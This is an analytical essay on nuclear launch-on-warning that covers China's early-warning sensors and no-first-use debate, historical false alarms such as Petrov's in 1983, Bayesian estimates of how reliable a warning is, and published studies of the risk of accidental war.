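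According to Asia Times (2025), Alex Richter argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China's work on early warning is closely tied to missile defence. Intercepting a long-range missile in mid-flight requires the same infrared satellites and long-range radars as launching on warning. If he is right, these sensors are weaker evidence of a new posture than Cheng thinks, though China could still use them to launch on warning.

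The silos could also help a force that rides out an attack, as the multiple shelters once proposed for American missiles would have. An enemy that did not know which 100 of the 320 silos held missiles would need 640 warheads to aim two at every silo.

Of these explanations, missile defence is probably the best for early launch itself, together with a simpler one from Kristensen and colleagues. The United States and Russia both keep solid-fuel missiles in silos, have the sensors to launch them before an attack lands, and insist that this is stabilising. It would not be surprising if China had concluded that a great power's nuclear force should work the same way.

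### No first use

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances." Chinese officials and officers disagree about whether an early-warning counterstrike would break that promise.

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, holds that launch on warning would be consistent with no first use. It says China could, when possible and necessary, launch after "truly ascertaining that the enemy has already launched nuclear missiles against us" but before those missiles exploded. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, disagreed in 2019. According to Cheng, he called on all nuclear states to abandon launch on warning, which he said would violate no first use.

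The textbook treats the enemy's launch as the first use. This is reasonable if the attack is real, since the enemy has already started the war. But if the alarm is false, nobody else has launched, and China would be the first to use nuclear weapons under any interpretation. A government that launches on warning can therefore promise only that it will not knowingly strike first. China's promise is stronger than that, and of the two positions, only Fu's rules out breaking it by mistake.

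The textbook's demand for certainty reduces the risk but cannot remove it, because sensors cannot confirm that the missiles in flight are nuclear.

Logan and Saunders take a middle position. According to Asia Times, they argue that launch on warning would not formally abandon no first use, because retaliation would still follow the detection of an attack. In practice, it would stretch the policy by leaving less time for a decision, making mistakes more likely and possibly requiring Xi to pre-delegate authority. Pre-delegation would be the sharpest break with Chinese tradition and, for the reasons Cheng gives, is also the least likely of the three.

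It is unclear whose views shape policy. Fu spoke for a ministry that does not control the missiles. The academy advises the people who do, but Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on China, cautions that Chinese military textbooks do not necessarily reflect the leaders' views. Zhao doubts that nuclear experts have much influence on Xi. The government's April 2026 statement that a counterstrike will follow if the country "suffers" a nuclear attack seems closer to Fu's position, though a government that wanted to launch while enemy missiles were still in flight could say that the country was already suffering an attack.

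The 2020 edition of the textbook leaves out the passage on early-warning counterstrikes, although it calls for missiles that can launch soon after an order. Cheng infers that China wants to be able to launch quickly without committing itself to firing before impact. The omission may mean less than that, because the two editions may be different books written by different institutions. Cheng attributes both to the Academy of Military Science, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite the 2020 edition as a publication of the National Defense University.

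Chinese writers have also argued about whether to keep the no-first-use promise. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired PLA major general who wants to keep it, reported that its opponents thought it would put China in a "very passive position" in a war over Taiwan. Engineers at the Rocket Force's university have argued similarly that an early-warning counterstrike would free China from having to wait passively for nuclear explosions before it could reply. Such a counterstrike is an attractive compromise for an officer who dislikes waiting but does not want to challenge official policy openly. Pan described support for abandoning the promise as a minority opinion, and Cheng finds no sign that this has changed.

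The promise was never quite as absolute as its wording suggests. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if someone attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Kristensen and colleagues also argue, citing Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, that new silos, sensors and exercises do not necessarily show a more aggressive posture. China may only want to be able to disperse its missiles and launch them quickly in a crisis, without firing first or on warning.

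### Sensor fusion and false alarms

If China did launch on warning, much would depend on how it checked the warning. It now has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require both to confirm an attack (dual phenomenology), as the United States does. Richter and Tom think it probably does not, mainly because of Chinese interest in sensor fusion.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one assessment, often with machine learning. Suppose satellite data and radar data are each scored from 0 to 10 as evidence of an attack. A rule of dual phenomenology might require at least 6 from both. A fused system that adds the scores and reports an attack at 12 would report one if the satellite data scored 10 and the radar data scored 2, even though the radars had detected almost nothing. An officer who received only the total could not tell that most of it came from one kind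 of sensor.

Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working if a sensor fails, and it is faster than waiting for separate teams to agree. Richter and Tom describe dual phenomenology as a decision to give up some of these benefits for an independent check. They worry that officers with a few minutes left would trust a high-confidence fused result and skip the check.

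Several Chinese studies have sought to improve early warning. Researchers at the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a data fusion system to detect ballistic missiles faster and with more automation. Other researchers with PLA ties used AI models to combine readings from several sensors into a single identification. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide.

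Richter and Tom also see a preference for speed. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about false negatives, such as missing a real attack. More recently, the director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed the command system.

Chinese experts have considered the risk of false alarms. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes them in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. A writer in the PLA's newspaper in 2021 used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, which Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to adopt. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would produce more false alarms, which Richter and Tom read as an indirect criticism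 of China's plans. Richter and Tom found little discussion of political rules for handling a doubtful warning, and most of the proposed remedies were technical.

This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the claim in Richter and Tom's summary that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology. The studies they cite are about recognising missiles, and engineers can publish an algorithm that never enters service. Even if this one entered service, launch rules could still require officers to look at the satellite and radar reports separately. A country with a small arsenal and, in 2018, few warning satellites would also naturally worry about false negatives.

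Richter and Tom acknowledge most of this. They write that fusion does not necessarily exclude dual phenomenology, and that nobody outside China can judge this with high confidence. They would change their minds if they saw evidence that officers treat fused results only as advice, that separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more openly. Few such signs have appeared in Chinese journals. But China barely acknowledges that its silo fields exist, so its not having published a rule for confirming an attack is only weak evidence that no such rule exists.

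## Warning time and false alarms

A state that launches on warning has only the minutes of a missile's flight to discover that the warning is false. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by US Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh, sets out how the American system of the early 1980s would use those minutes. Her timeline is old, but ballistic missiles still take about as long to arrive, and the United States still relies on infrared satellites backed by radar for warning.

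### From launch to impact

About 30 seconds after an ICBM lifts off, satellites send a first report of a possible launch. A fuller report at two minutes gives the launch point and direction. The warning computers take another half-minute to classify the launch as threatening or harmless.

Duty officers at four command posts then confer. One post belongs to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Officers there telephone the sensor sites to check that their screens show the same thing. If they do, NORAD's commander calls a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Meanwhile a ground radar has to detect the missile, which happens three to seven minutes after the computers classify it. The commander then states high or low confidence that the attack is real. The president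 joins only the last meeting, the "missile attack conference", which nobody had called when Marsh wrote.

Carrying out an order to fire also takes time. Staff must encrypt and send it, and crews must decode it, check it and launch. Marsh allowed three minutes for this if everything went as it did in exercises, and six if a real order caused shock and confusion.

| Minutes after launch | ICBM | Submarine missile from about 1,000 miles |
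|---|---|---|
| Satellites report launch point and direction | 2 | 2 |
| Computers classify the launch | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms it | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment for an order, if launching takes six minutes | 24 | 6 |
| Last moment for an order, if launching takes three minutes | 27 | 9 |
| Impact | 30 | 12 |
| **Minutes left for the president** | **14 to 21** | **0 to 3** |

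The ICBM figures are close to the 20 minutes that Montoya and Kemp gave as the most a president could expect. In a submarine attack, the president gets only three minutes, even if the radar confirms the launch as early as possible and the crews are quick. If the confirmation or the crews are slow, no time remains. A missile on a low, flat path takes longer to appear on radar, and one fired from 500 miles away arrives sooner, so in either case the president may have no time to decide.

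Estimates of the launch time have varied widely. A McDonnell Douglas study published by the National Security Archive estimated that crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order, plus four more for decoding messages and transmitting the launch command. That would have left the president only five to nine minutes to decide in an ICBM attack. Blair, who had served on a launch crew, told the Archive that it took three minutes at most and that the longer figure probably came from the late 1960s.

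A pin-down attack by submarines could also shorten the time available to respond to ICBMs. Missiles lose the protection of their silos when they launch, so crews might have to hold them until the explosions overhead stopped. If the submarines and ICBMs fired together, the first explosions would come within about 12 minutes, and a president who wanted to launch would have to do so before then. High-altitude explosions can also disrupt long-range radio, and Marsh thought the first could come seven minutes after a submarine launch.

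The attacker would then have to keep the explosions going for about 18 minutes, until the ICBMs landed, which would use up many warheads. The McDonnell Douglas engineers thought it would be several years before the Soviet Union could do this, and that making the missiles more resistant to radiation could defeat the attempt. Pin-down affects the risk of accidental war mainly because planners fear it. Explosions over the silos would confirm that an attack was real, but a president who expects them at the twelfth minute has less time at the sixth to question the warning.

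### What a second sensor adds

Waiting for radar leaves the president less time to decide. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses estimates of decision time from the 1980s, which are listed in its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013). The best guess for an ICBM attack on the United States is about 20 minutes if one kind of sensor is enough and 15 if both must agree. For Russia the figures are 16 and 11, so requiring a second sensor shortens decision time by about five minutes in both cases.

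Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree catches mistakes that only one of them makes. An infrared satellite detects heat and can mistake reflected sunlight for a rocket. A radar detects objects, and in the 1980s NORAD had to distinguish incoming warheads from more than 4,000 objects already in space. Sunlight reflected off a cloud produces no radar echo, and a dead satellite has no burning engine for an infrared sensor to detect. McDonnell Douglas engineers called the chance of matching false alarms from two such sensors "infinitesimal".

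That assumes the sensors have nothing in common, but their data pass through some of the same computers and communication lines. In Marsh's time, most radar data went only to NORAD, and the other command posts received NORAD's analysis of it. A fault at NORAD could make every command post's screens show an attack that no sensor had detected.

If a country launches a satellite or tests a missile, infrared and radar sensors will both correctly detect a rocket, but officers may still misjudge its purpose. A third kind of sensor would not necessarily prevent this mistake, but advance notice from the launching country would help if it reached the right people.

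The rule for combining evidence may also change in a crisis. According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and any two of them could justify high confidence, so one sensor was enough if intelligence already pointed to an attack. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained failure as a sign of attack. Taken literally, these rules could have given a president a high-confidence warning when the only new event was a broken radar. Dual phenomenology would then have protected less against false alarms in a crisis, when leaders were also more likely to believe them.

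A more recent source is a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) explains that American officers still detect a launch, judge whether it is threatening or harmless, and then issue a notification. They can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

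The same satellites and ground stations also serve a faster warning system for American forces abroad. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders accept more false reports to get earlier ones. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report from the faster system, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. Hayes cautions that the instruction containing these rules may no longer be in force. Still, it shows that designers may end up using the same equipment to provide a reliable warning for the president and a quick one for troops.

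### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training tape had entered the live warning system. Officers held a threat assessment conference, and fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Within minutes, the officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert.

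The next June, displays at Strategic Air Command showed a few missiles coming from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers on the screens changed in ways that didn't fit a real attack, and the sensor sites again reported no missiles. A failing computer chip had put false missile counts into the test messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

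In both years the error arose downstream of the sensors, and people found it by asking the sensor sites. Marsh wrote that this was true of all six threat assessment conferences between 1978 and 1980, because each time the site's display showed no sign of a launch. She may have overgeneralised. Odom's 4 a.m. call in October 1979 concerned a missile that one radar had reported, and that report probably led to one of the two conferences held that year. If so, the alarm came from the sensor itself, and telephoning the site would not have been enough to dismiss it.

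### Petrov and the satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, data from a Soviet Oko satellite indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with so few missiles, and Soviet radars never detected any. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds registered on the satellite's sensors as the glow of rocket engines.

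Petrov made the right judgement under great pressure, but accounts differ on what would have happened if he had passed the warning on as genuine. In many popular accounts, the Soviet Union would have launched. On Podvig's reading of Soviet procedure, the leaders might have sent the preliminary command but would still have waited for nuclear explosions before firing. Russian officials have also said that no launch decision could have rested on one source of data.

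Russian officials have an interest in saying so, but the Soviet command system that Podvig describes makes the claim credible. The timing is the best reason for some doubt. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Barrett and colleagues count the weeks around the shootdown among the periods of heightened Soviet alert. If Blair was right that launch on warning had become central to Soviet planning, a confirmed report from Petrov's centre would have been much more dangerous. Petrov probably spared the leadership a frightening conference call, but whether he also prevented a war depends on which account of Soviet practice is correct.

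### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin through his nuclear briefcase, a portable link to the command system. After several minutes, the rocket's path showed that it would not land in Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

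Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which warning data led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear reply, and it is uncertain how seriously Yeltsin considered one. He announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and sceptics suspect that he exaggerated the episode for political effect. Even if his account is accurate, under the procedure that Podvig describes he could have done everything he claimed without coming close to ordering a launch.

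Even in the least alarming account, the warning about a harmless rocket went further up the chain of command than the warnings caused by the training tape and the faulty chip. The radar operators had detected a real object in flight, so they only had to correct their identification of it.

### The 20,784 false indications

The Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States between 1977 and 1984. *Let's go No-LOW* repeats the figure and adds that more than 5% were serious enough to need a second look. The average of about seven a day is less alarming than it sounds because of what the group counted as a false indication.

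The yearly figures NORAD gave Marsh stop at 1983 and include 17,796 routine conferences about missile displays. If the larger count of 20,784 uses the same series, the other 2,988 took place in 1984, a number in line with the years just before. NORAD's officers also held 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats. That is 5.6% of the routine total, and presumably the group's "more than 5 percent". Only six alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

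Most of the 20,784 were therefore probably routine events that the officers resolved by their usual procedures. Marsh explains that NORAD recorded every launch it detected, including Soviet tests it already knew about. These were "false" only in the sense that nobody was attacking the United States. Others came from natural effects, such as reflected sunlight, or from changes to the sensors.

The number of evaluations of possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributed the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Such a count can also rise because officers have become more careful. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released these figures since the mid-1980s, so the lack of later American alarms in the public record is weak evidence that there were none.

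### How likely is a warning to be true?

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack, because real attacks are so rare. Bayes's rule shows how this works. Let a be the probability that a real attack begins in a given ten-minute window, and f the probability of a false alarm in the same window. If the system never misses an attack, the probability that a warning is true is

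a / (a + f).

Suppose f is one in a million, or about one false alarm every 19 years, and a is one in a billion on an ordinary day. There are then a thousand false warnings for every real one, so a warning has only a 0.1% chance of being true.

Now suppose that a crisis raises a to one in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of an attack over a 13-day crisis is only a little under 2%. But an attack is now ten times as likely as a false alarm in any given window, so the same warning from the same sensor has a 91% chance of being true.

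Adding a second sensor multiplies f by s, the probability that the new sensor confirms a false alarm. Suppose that s is one in 1,000 and that the new sensor always confirms a real attack.

| Probability that the attack is real | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.1% | 91% |
| A second sensor confirms it, s = 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.99% |
| A second sensor confirms it, s = 1 in 10 | 1% | 99% |

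On a calm day, when two independent sensors both report an attack, there is still a 50% chance that there is none. If the sensors share a weakness, so that the second wrongly confirms one in ten of the first's false alarms, their agreement is very weak evidence of an attack. In a crisis, the warning looks convincing in every row of the table.

The second sensor is most useful in a crisis when it detects nothing. Suppose it would miss one real attack in 100. If the first sensor reports an attack and the second detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 91% to about 9%. The 91% probability exceeds some of the launch thresholds worked out earlier, so a leader who acts on the first report alone could launch before learning that the alarm was probably false.

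The crisis figures also depend on a, which nobody can measure. Officials have to judge it from intelligence, the enemy's movements and their own fear. If they believe that an attack has become 10,000 times more likely, they will be 91% sure that a warning is real, whether or not that belief is right. The false alarm rate, f, may also rise in a crisis, because forces move more and operators look harder for signs of attack. If f rose tenfold, confidence in a crisis warning from one sensor would fall to 50%.

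### Attempts to calculate the risk

Three studies used NORAD's alarm counts from these years and reached very different conclusions. Marsh counted the six threat assessment conferences over six years as false alarms, or one a year. If the president were willing to launch on warning from only one kind of sensor, she wrote, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year. It would usually be longer, because an alarm would have to last long enough to persuade him.

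If both kinds of sensor had to agree, a mistaken launch would require a second false alarm to start within 27 minutes of the first, leaving at least three minutes of overlap in which to launch. With one alarm a year at random times, the probability is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about one in 19,500. Marsh concluded that the expected wait for such a coincidence was at least 19,467 years. For submarine missiles the window is nine minutes, which lengthens the wait to about 58,000 years.

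These long waits depend on her assumption that the alarms are independent. If one alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, there would be a double alarm about once a century. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in shared equipment, so one in 100 does not seem too high a guess. A double alarm would still lead to war only if it lasted and the president chose to fire.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, were more worried about a crisis. They modelled the sequence of warning and launch and found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they were willing to launch on warning. They thought both superpowers would adopt that policy in a serious crisis. On that assumption, they estimated that about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

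Their approach focuses on alarms that officers cannot explain before time runs out. If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of y minutes, the chance that it remains unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of y from this work, with 3.5 minutes as the most likely value. At that average, about 0.3% of alarms would remain unresolved after the 20.25 minutes available in an ICBM attack, and about 40% after the 3.25 minutes available in a submarine attack.

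At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, officers would face about 21 in a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one would remain unresolved at the deadline would be about 6% if all of them looked like ICBMs and nearly 100% if all of them looked like submarine missiles. A mixture of the two could easily give a result near 50%, which would depend more on the assumed mixture than on the number of alarms.

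The year before, Marsh had objected to an earlier model by two of the same researchers, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey. They had treated every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would be automatic if the alarm took too long to resolve. The assumption of automatic retaliation is the weakest part of that approach, because a president frightened by an unexplained signal in a crisis could still decide not to fire. The 50% in the 1986 study is the chance of a dangerous alarm once a long crisis has begun, and Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often such crises happen.

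Barrett and colleagues tried to fill that gap by estimating the yearly probability that either the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false warning. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure, and assigned each event a range of possible rates or probabilities. A computer then sampled values from those ranges 10,000 times.

They put the most likely chance of a US-Russian crisis at 2% a year, equivalent to counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years. They assumed each crisis would last 13 to 30 days. In calm periods, an ordinary false alarm could cause a war only if it reached a threat assessment conference. In a crisis, a lesser alarm could cause one if officers failed to resolve it in time. They also included nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but it contributed far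 less to the risk of war than ordinary false alarms.

Their average estimate was 2% a year and their median 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. The 0.9% median also fell to 0.3% if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because officers would have more time to recognise a false alarm.

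The hardest number to estimate was the chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. No leader has ever done so, so there is no rate to measure. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which averages 50%. For calm periods, they counted Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995 as their one observation, which lowers the average to a third. A one-in-three chance of launching on a false alarm in a calm period seems implausibly high.

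Halving the number of false alarms reduced Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the risk by less than half. They used past alarms that went no further as evidence that the next one would go no further either. Assuming fewer alarms left them with less of this evidence, which raised the estimated chance that each alarm would reach a leader. They recognised that some of their probabilities were probably too high, but also that they had left out many possible kinds of failure. They advised readers to give more weight to the ranges than to any one result.

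The three studies differ mostly in their assumptions about how leaders would behave. Marsh's longest waits assume a president who insists on two sensors, while Wallace and colleagues' 50% figure assumes leaders who have stopped insisting on them. More data on sensors would not settle which assumption is right, and a president's response can't be tested thousands of times, as a valve can. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that analysing sequences of events can give a numerical risk for a catastrophe that has never happened, but sees significant challenges in applying the method, which was developed for nuclear power and spaceflight, to deterrence.

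Hellman roughly estimated the risk of deterrence failing from any cause at about 1% a year. The median from Barrett and colleagues is close to this, but they used his estimate of how often crises occur, so their result does not independently confirm his.

The absence of a nuclear war does not narrow the range much either. Barrett and colleagues applied their model to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. The chance of getting through that period without a war would have been about 7% if the yearly risk had been 7%, 47% if it had been 2%, and 99% if it had been 0.02%. The absence of war is therefore some evidence against the highest estimates, but we cannot use it to distinguish a yearly risk of 2% from one of 0.02% with any confidence.

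## Whether launch on warning makes war less or more likely

A policy that risks a mistaken war could still be worth having if it prevented enough deliberate ones. Governments rarely make this comparison in public. McDonnell (2018), in *Prove It*, criticized the Trump administration for taking the threat of a surprise attack for granted in its 2018 nuclear review and never weighing it against the danger of keeping missiles ready to fire promptly.

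### The case for keeping the option

Defenders of launch on warning argue, as Harold Brown did in 1970, that an attacker has less reason to strike silos that may be empty. The threat can deter even if the attacker is unsure it would be carried out. A Russian planner who thought there was a 30% chance that the American president would fire in time would also have to expect a 30% chance that the strike on the silos would fail.

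In War on the Rocks, Lowther and Williams also argue that if American missiles were off alert, Russia could fire one warhead at each silo, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and fire again at those. If the missiles are ready to launch, Russia has to send everything at once. Suppose there are 400 silos and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. Two waves would take 480 warheads, 400 in the first and 80 in the second, and leave about 16 missiles. To get the same result in one wave, Russia would need 800 warheads.

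This is a good reason to keep missiles ready to fire, but not to fire them on warning. If crews waited for the first explosions and then launched the surviving missiles within minutes, the attacker would still have no time to study satellite images. Lowther and Williams don't separate the two because they think the United States could prove it had given up launch on warning only by taking its missiles off alert.

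Some defenders also see value in the danger that a hurried president would overreact. Blair cites a 2019 report from the Pentagon's in-house think tank, which argued that this danger makes Russia less confident that it could control a nuclear war after striking first. Blair thought it was reckless to rely on this.

But Blair also supplied the most serious argument for early launch. He thought the American command network would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, although the submarines could last for months. If he was right, a president who gave up early launch before repairing the network would tempt an enemy to attack it.

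Lowther and Williams compare the safeguards against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but no hole runs through the whole stack, and some safeguard has caught every error so far. Blair's account of the two most frightening American false alarms is less reassuring. The warning crews cancelled both alarms, but they took eight minutes, which is longer than launch on warning permits. Procedure allowed three, and their superiors fired them for the delay.

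### The case against it

The president would have very little time to decide whether to launch. In Blair's timeline for a Russian ICBM attack, an officer briefs the president nine or ten minutes after the launch, and the president has to choose by about the seventeenth minute. That leaves roughly six minutes after the briefing, less than half the shortest time in Marsh's ICBM timeline. The two timelines differ mainly because Blair allows about ten minutes to send the order, check it and fire the missiles in a staggered salvo, while Marsh allowed three to six. Radar, the second kind of sensor to report, confirms the attack between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, so most of the president's time may have passed by then.

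The evidence would also be incomplete. Montoya and Kemp point out in War on the Rocks that Russia has flight-tested unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, a base that also has nuclear missiles in silos, and that sensors could not distinguish between the two. It is also harder to predict where newer missiles that change direction in flight will land. Blair says that officials notified George W. Bush and Barack Obama several times of ambiguous missile threats while the missiles were in the air, and that this never happened during the Cold War. The published American alarm counts stop in the mid-1980s, so they probably understate how often a doubtful warning reaches the president.

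The launch procedure may push a president towards launching early, although Lowther and Williams insist that early launch is only an option. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the American strategic forces, told an interviewer that planners had "powerfully biased" the president's decision towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair reports that people who play the president in exercises still complain that the procedure "jams" them into deciding too soon. Butler and two other former heads of Strategic Command, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have called for an end to launch under attack.

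A hurried president could also respond badly to a real attack. A retired general told Blair that Jimmy Carter once answered a limited Soviet strike in an exercise with a massive counterattack, which would almost certainly have led Moscow to attack American cities with the missiles it had held back. Nobody could have recalled the American missiles if Carter had changed his mind.

Launch on warning may also be least dependable against a well-planned attack. Lowther and Williams expect any real attack to begin with attempts to blind the American warning satellites and disrupt the command system. Montoya and Kemp note that without satellites the United States could not meet its own requirement for two kinds of sensor, and ask whether a president would then fire on radar data alone. An attacker who planned to blind the satellites would still be unsure whether the president would fire, so the option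 would keep some deterrent value, though much less than if launch were certain.

### Comparing the two risks

Let D be the amount by which launch on warning lowers the yearly probability of a deliberate attack. Let f now stand for the number of serious false alarms a year, meaning those that reach a leader as a possible attack, and q for the chance that one of them causes a launch. Launch on warning lowers the total risk of war only if

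D > f × q.

If there is one serious false alarm every 20 years (f = 0.05) and one in a hundred leads to a launch (q = 0.01), launch on warning makes war less likely only if it lowers the yearly probability of a deliberate attack by more than 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

| Chance that a serious false alarm causes a launch | Fall needed with one alarm every 20 years | Fall needed with one alarm every 2 years |
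|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

Whether launch on warning can cut the yearly risk of a deliberate attack by more than one in 2,000 depends on how high that risk would be without it. If the risk were one in 5,000, even deterring every attack would not be enough. If it were one in 1,000, launch on warning would have to deter more than half of the attacks.

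McDonnell thinks the risk of a surprise attack on the United States is probably not significant, because American submarines alone could destroy any attacker. If he is right, the submarines already provide nearly all the deterrence and D must be tiny. But if a state's retaliation would fail without early launch, its rivals may be tempted to attack, and the possibility of early launch may be most of what deters them. The case for launch on warning is therefore strongest where second-strike confidence is lowest. However, such a state might also have a new warning system and inexperienced crews, which would raise f and q.

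The formula includes only one country's false alarms. If that country's adoption of launch on warning leads its rival to adopt it too, the rival's false alarms must be added. If both countries had the values in the first example, D would have to exceed one in 1,000.

All these numbers change in a crisis. False alarms probably become more frequent, which raises f, and leaders who expect an attack are, as Blair wrote, "predisposed to believe the alarm bells", which raises q. Suppose that during a 30-day crisis serious false alarms come at ten times the usual rate and one in five would cause a launch. The chance of a mistaken launch in that month would be about 0.8%, the same as the chance over 16 calm years.

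A deliberate attack also becomes more likely in a crisis, so launch on warning could prevent more attacks. If the chance of an attack during the month would otherwise be 2%, launch on warning would have to deter about two in five such attacks to offset the risk of war it adds.

Launch on warning might deter a first strike less well in a crisis than in peacetime. In peacetime, a leader compares attacking with staying at peace, and the prospect of hitting silos whose missiles have already been launched is one more reason not to attack. A leader who thinks war is coming compares striking first with being struck. Empty silos still make a first strike less useful, but this leader also has to worry that the other side will fire on a false alarm. That worry is a reason to strike first, and to aim at the command system that early launch depends on.

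### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Schelling (1980) illustrated the fear of surprise attack with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. States have the same problem when one readies its missiles as a precaution. Its rival sees the preparations an attacker would make and readies its own.

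Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into war in this way, and his first model implied that they could not. Each side scores 1 if there is no war, h if it carries out a successful surprise attack, −h if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each also has a known probability P of attacking for no good reason. A rational player will attack deliberately only if the other side's P is greater than 1 − h. With h = 0.5, both hold back if each has a P of 0.2, and both attack if each has a P of 0.8. Fear of the other side's fear does not make an attack more likely, because either P alone is high enough to justify attacking or both players can see that it is not.

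The spiral appeared when Schelling gave the players imperfect warning systems. A system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A state that becomes more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence before it fires. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has good reason to accept weaker evidence too.

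In a simplified version of Schelling's model, each side's chance of a mistaken attack is a basic rate b plus k times the other side's chance. If k is below 1, both chances settle at b/(1 − k). With b at 1%, they settle at 2% when k is 0.5 and at 10% when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, each increase provokes another at least as large, so the chances never settle. Schelling's own equations are more complicated, but they too are stable only if each side reacts weakly enough to the other.

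Schelling also allowed for the opposite reaction. If a rival's higher alert makes it harder to surprise, attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences, so a sensible state might demand stronger evidence before firing. His model can therefore include the defenders' point about empty silos. His equations cannot determine which reaction is stronger, because that depends on what leaders fear more.

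### Powell's doubts

Robert Powell, a political scientist, doubted that this kind of fear leads to war as readily as many strategists assumed. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that stay completely stable even though each side would do better by striking first than second. He concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors that decide whether a crisis ends in war.

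*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) describes a crisis as a series of stages. At each stage, a state can back down or hold on a little longer and accept a slightly greater risk that events will get out of control. Leaders are usually very reluctant to raise that risk. If both sides know which of them is more determined, the less determined side does not start a crisis, because it knows it would eventually have to back down. Crises happen when the sides are unsure which is more determined. Even then, a frightened leader can concede the dispute, which is usually far better than a nuclear war.

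The record of actual crises supports his view so far. In October 1973 American officials ordered a worldwide alert during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and Blair and his crewmate took out their launch keys in a bunker in Montana. Soviet forces were also on high alert, according to Blair, but neither side attacked.

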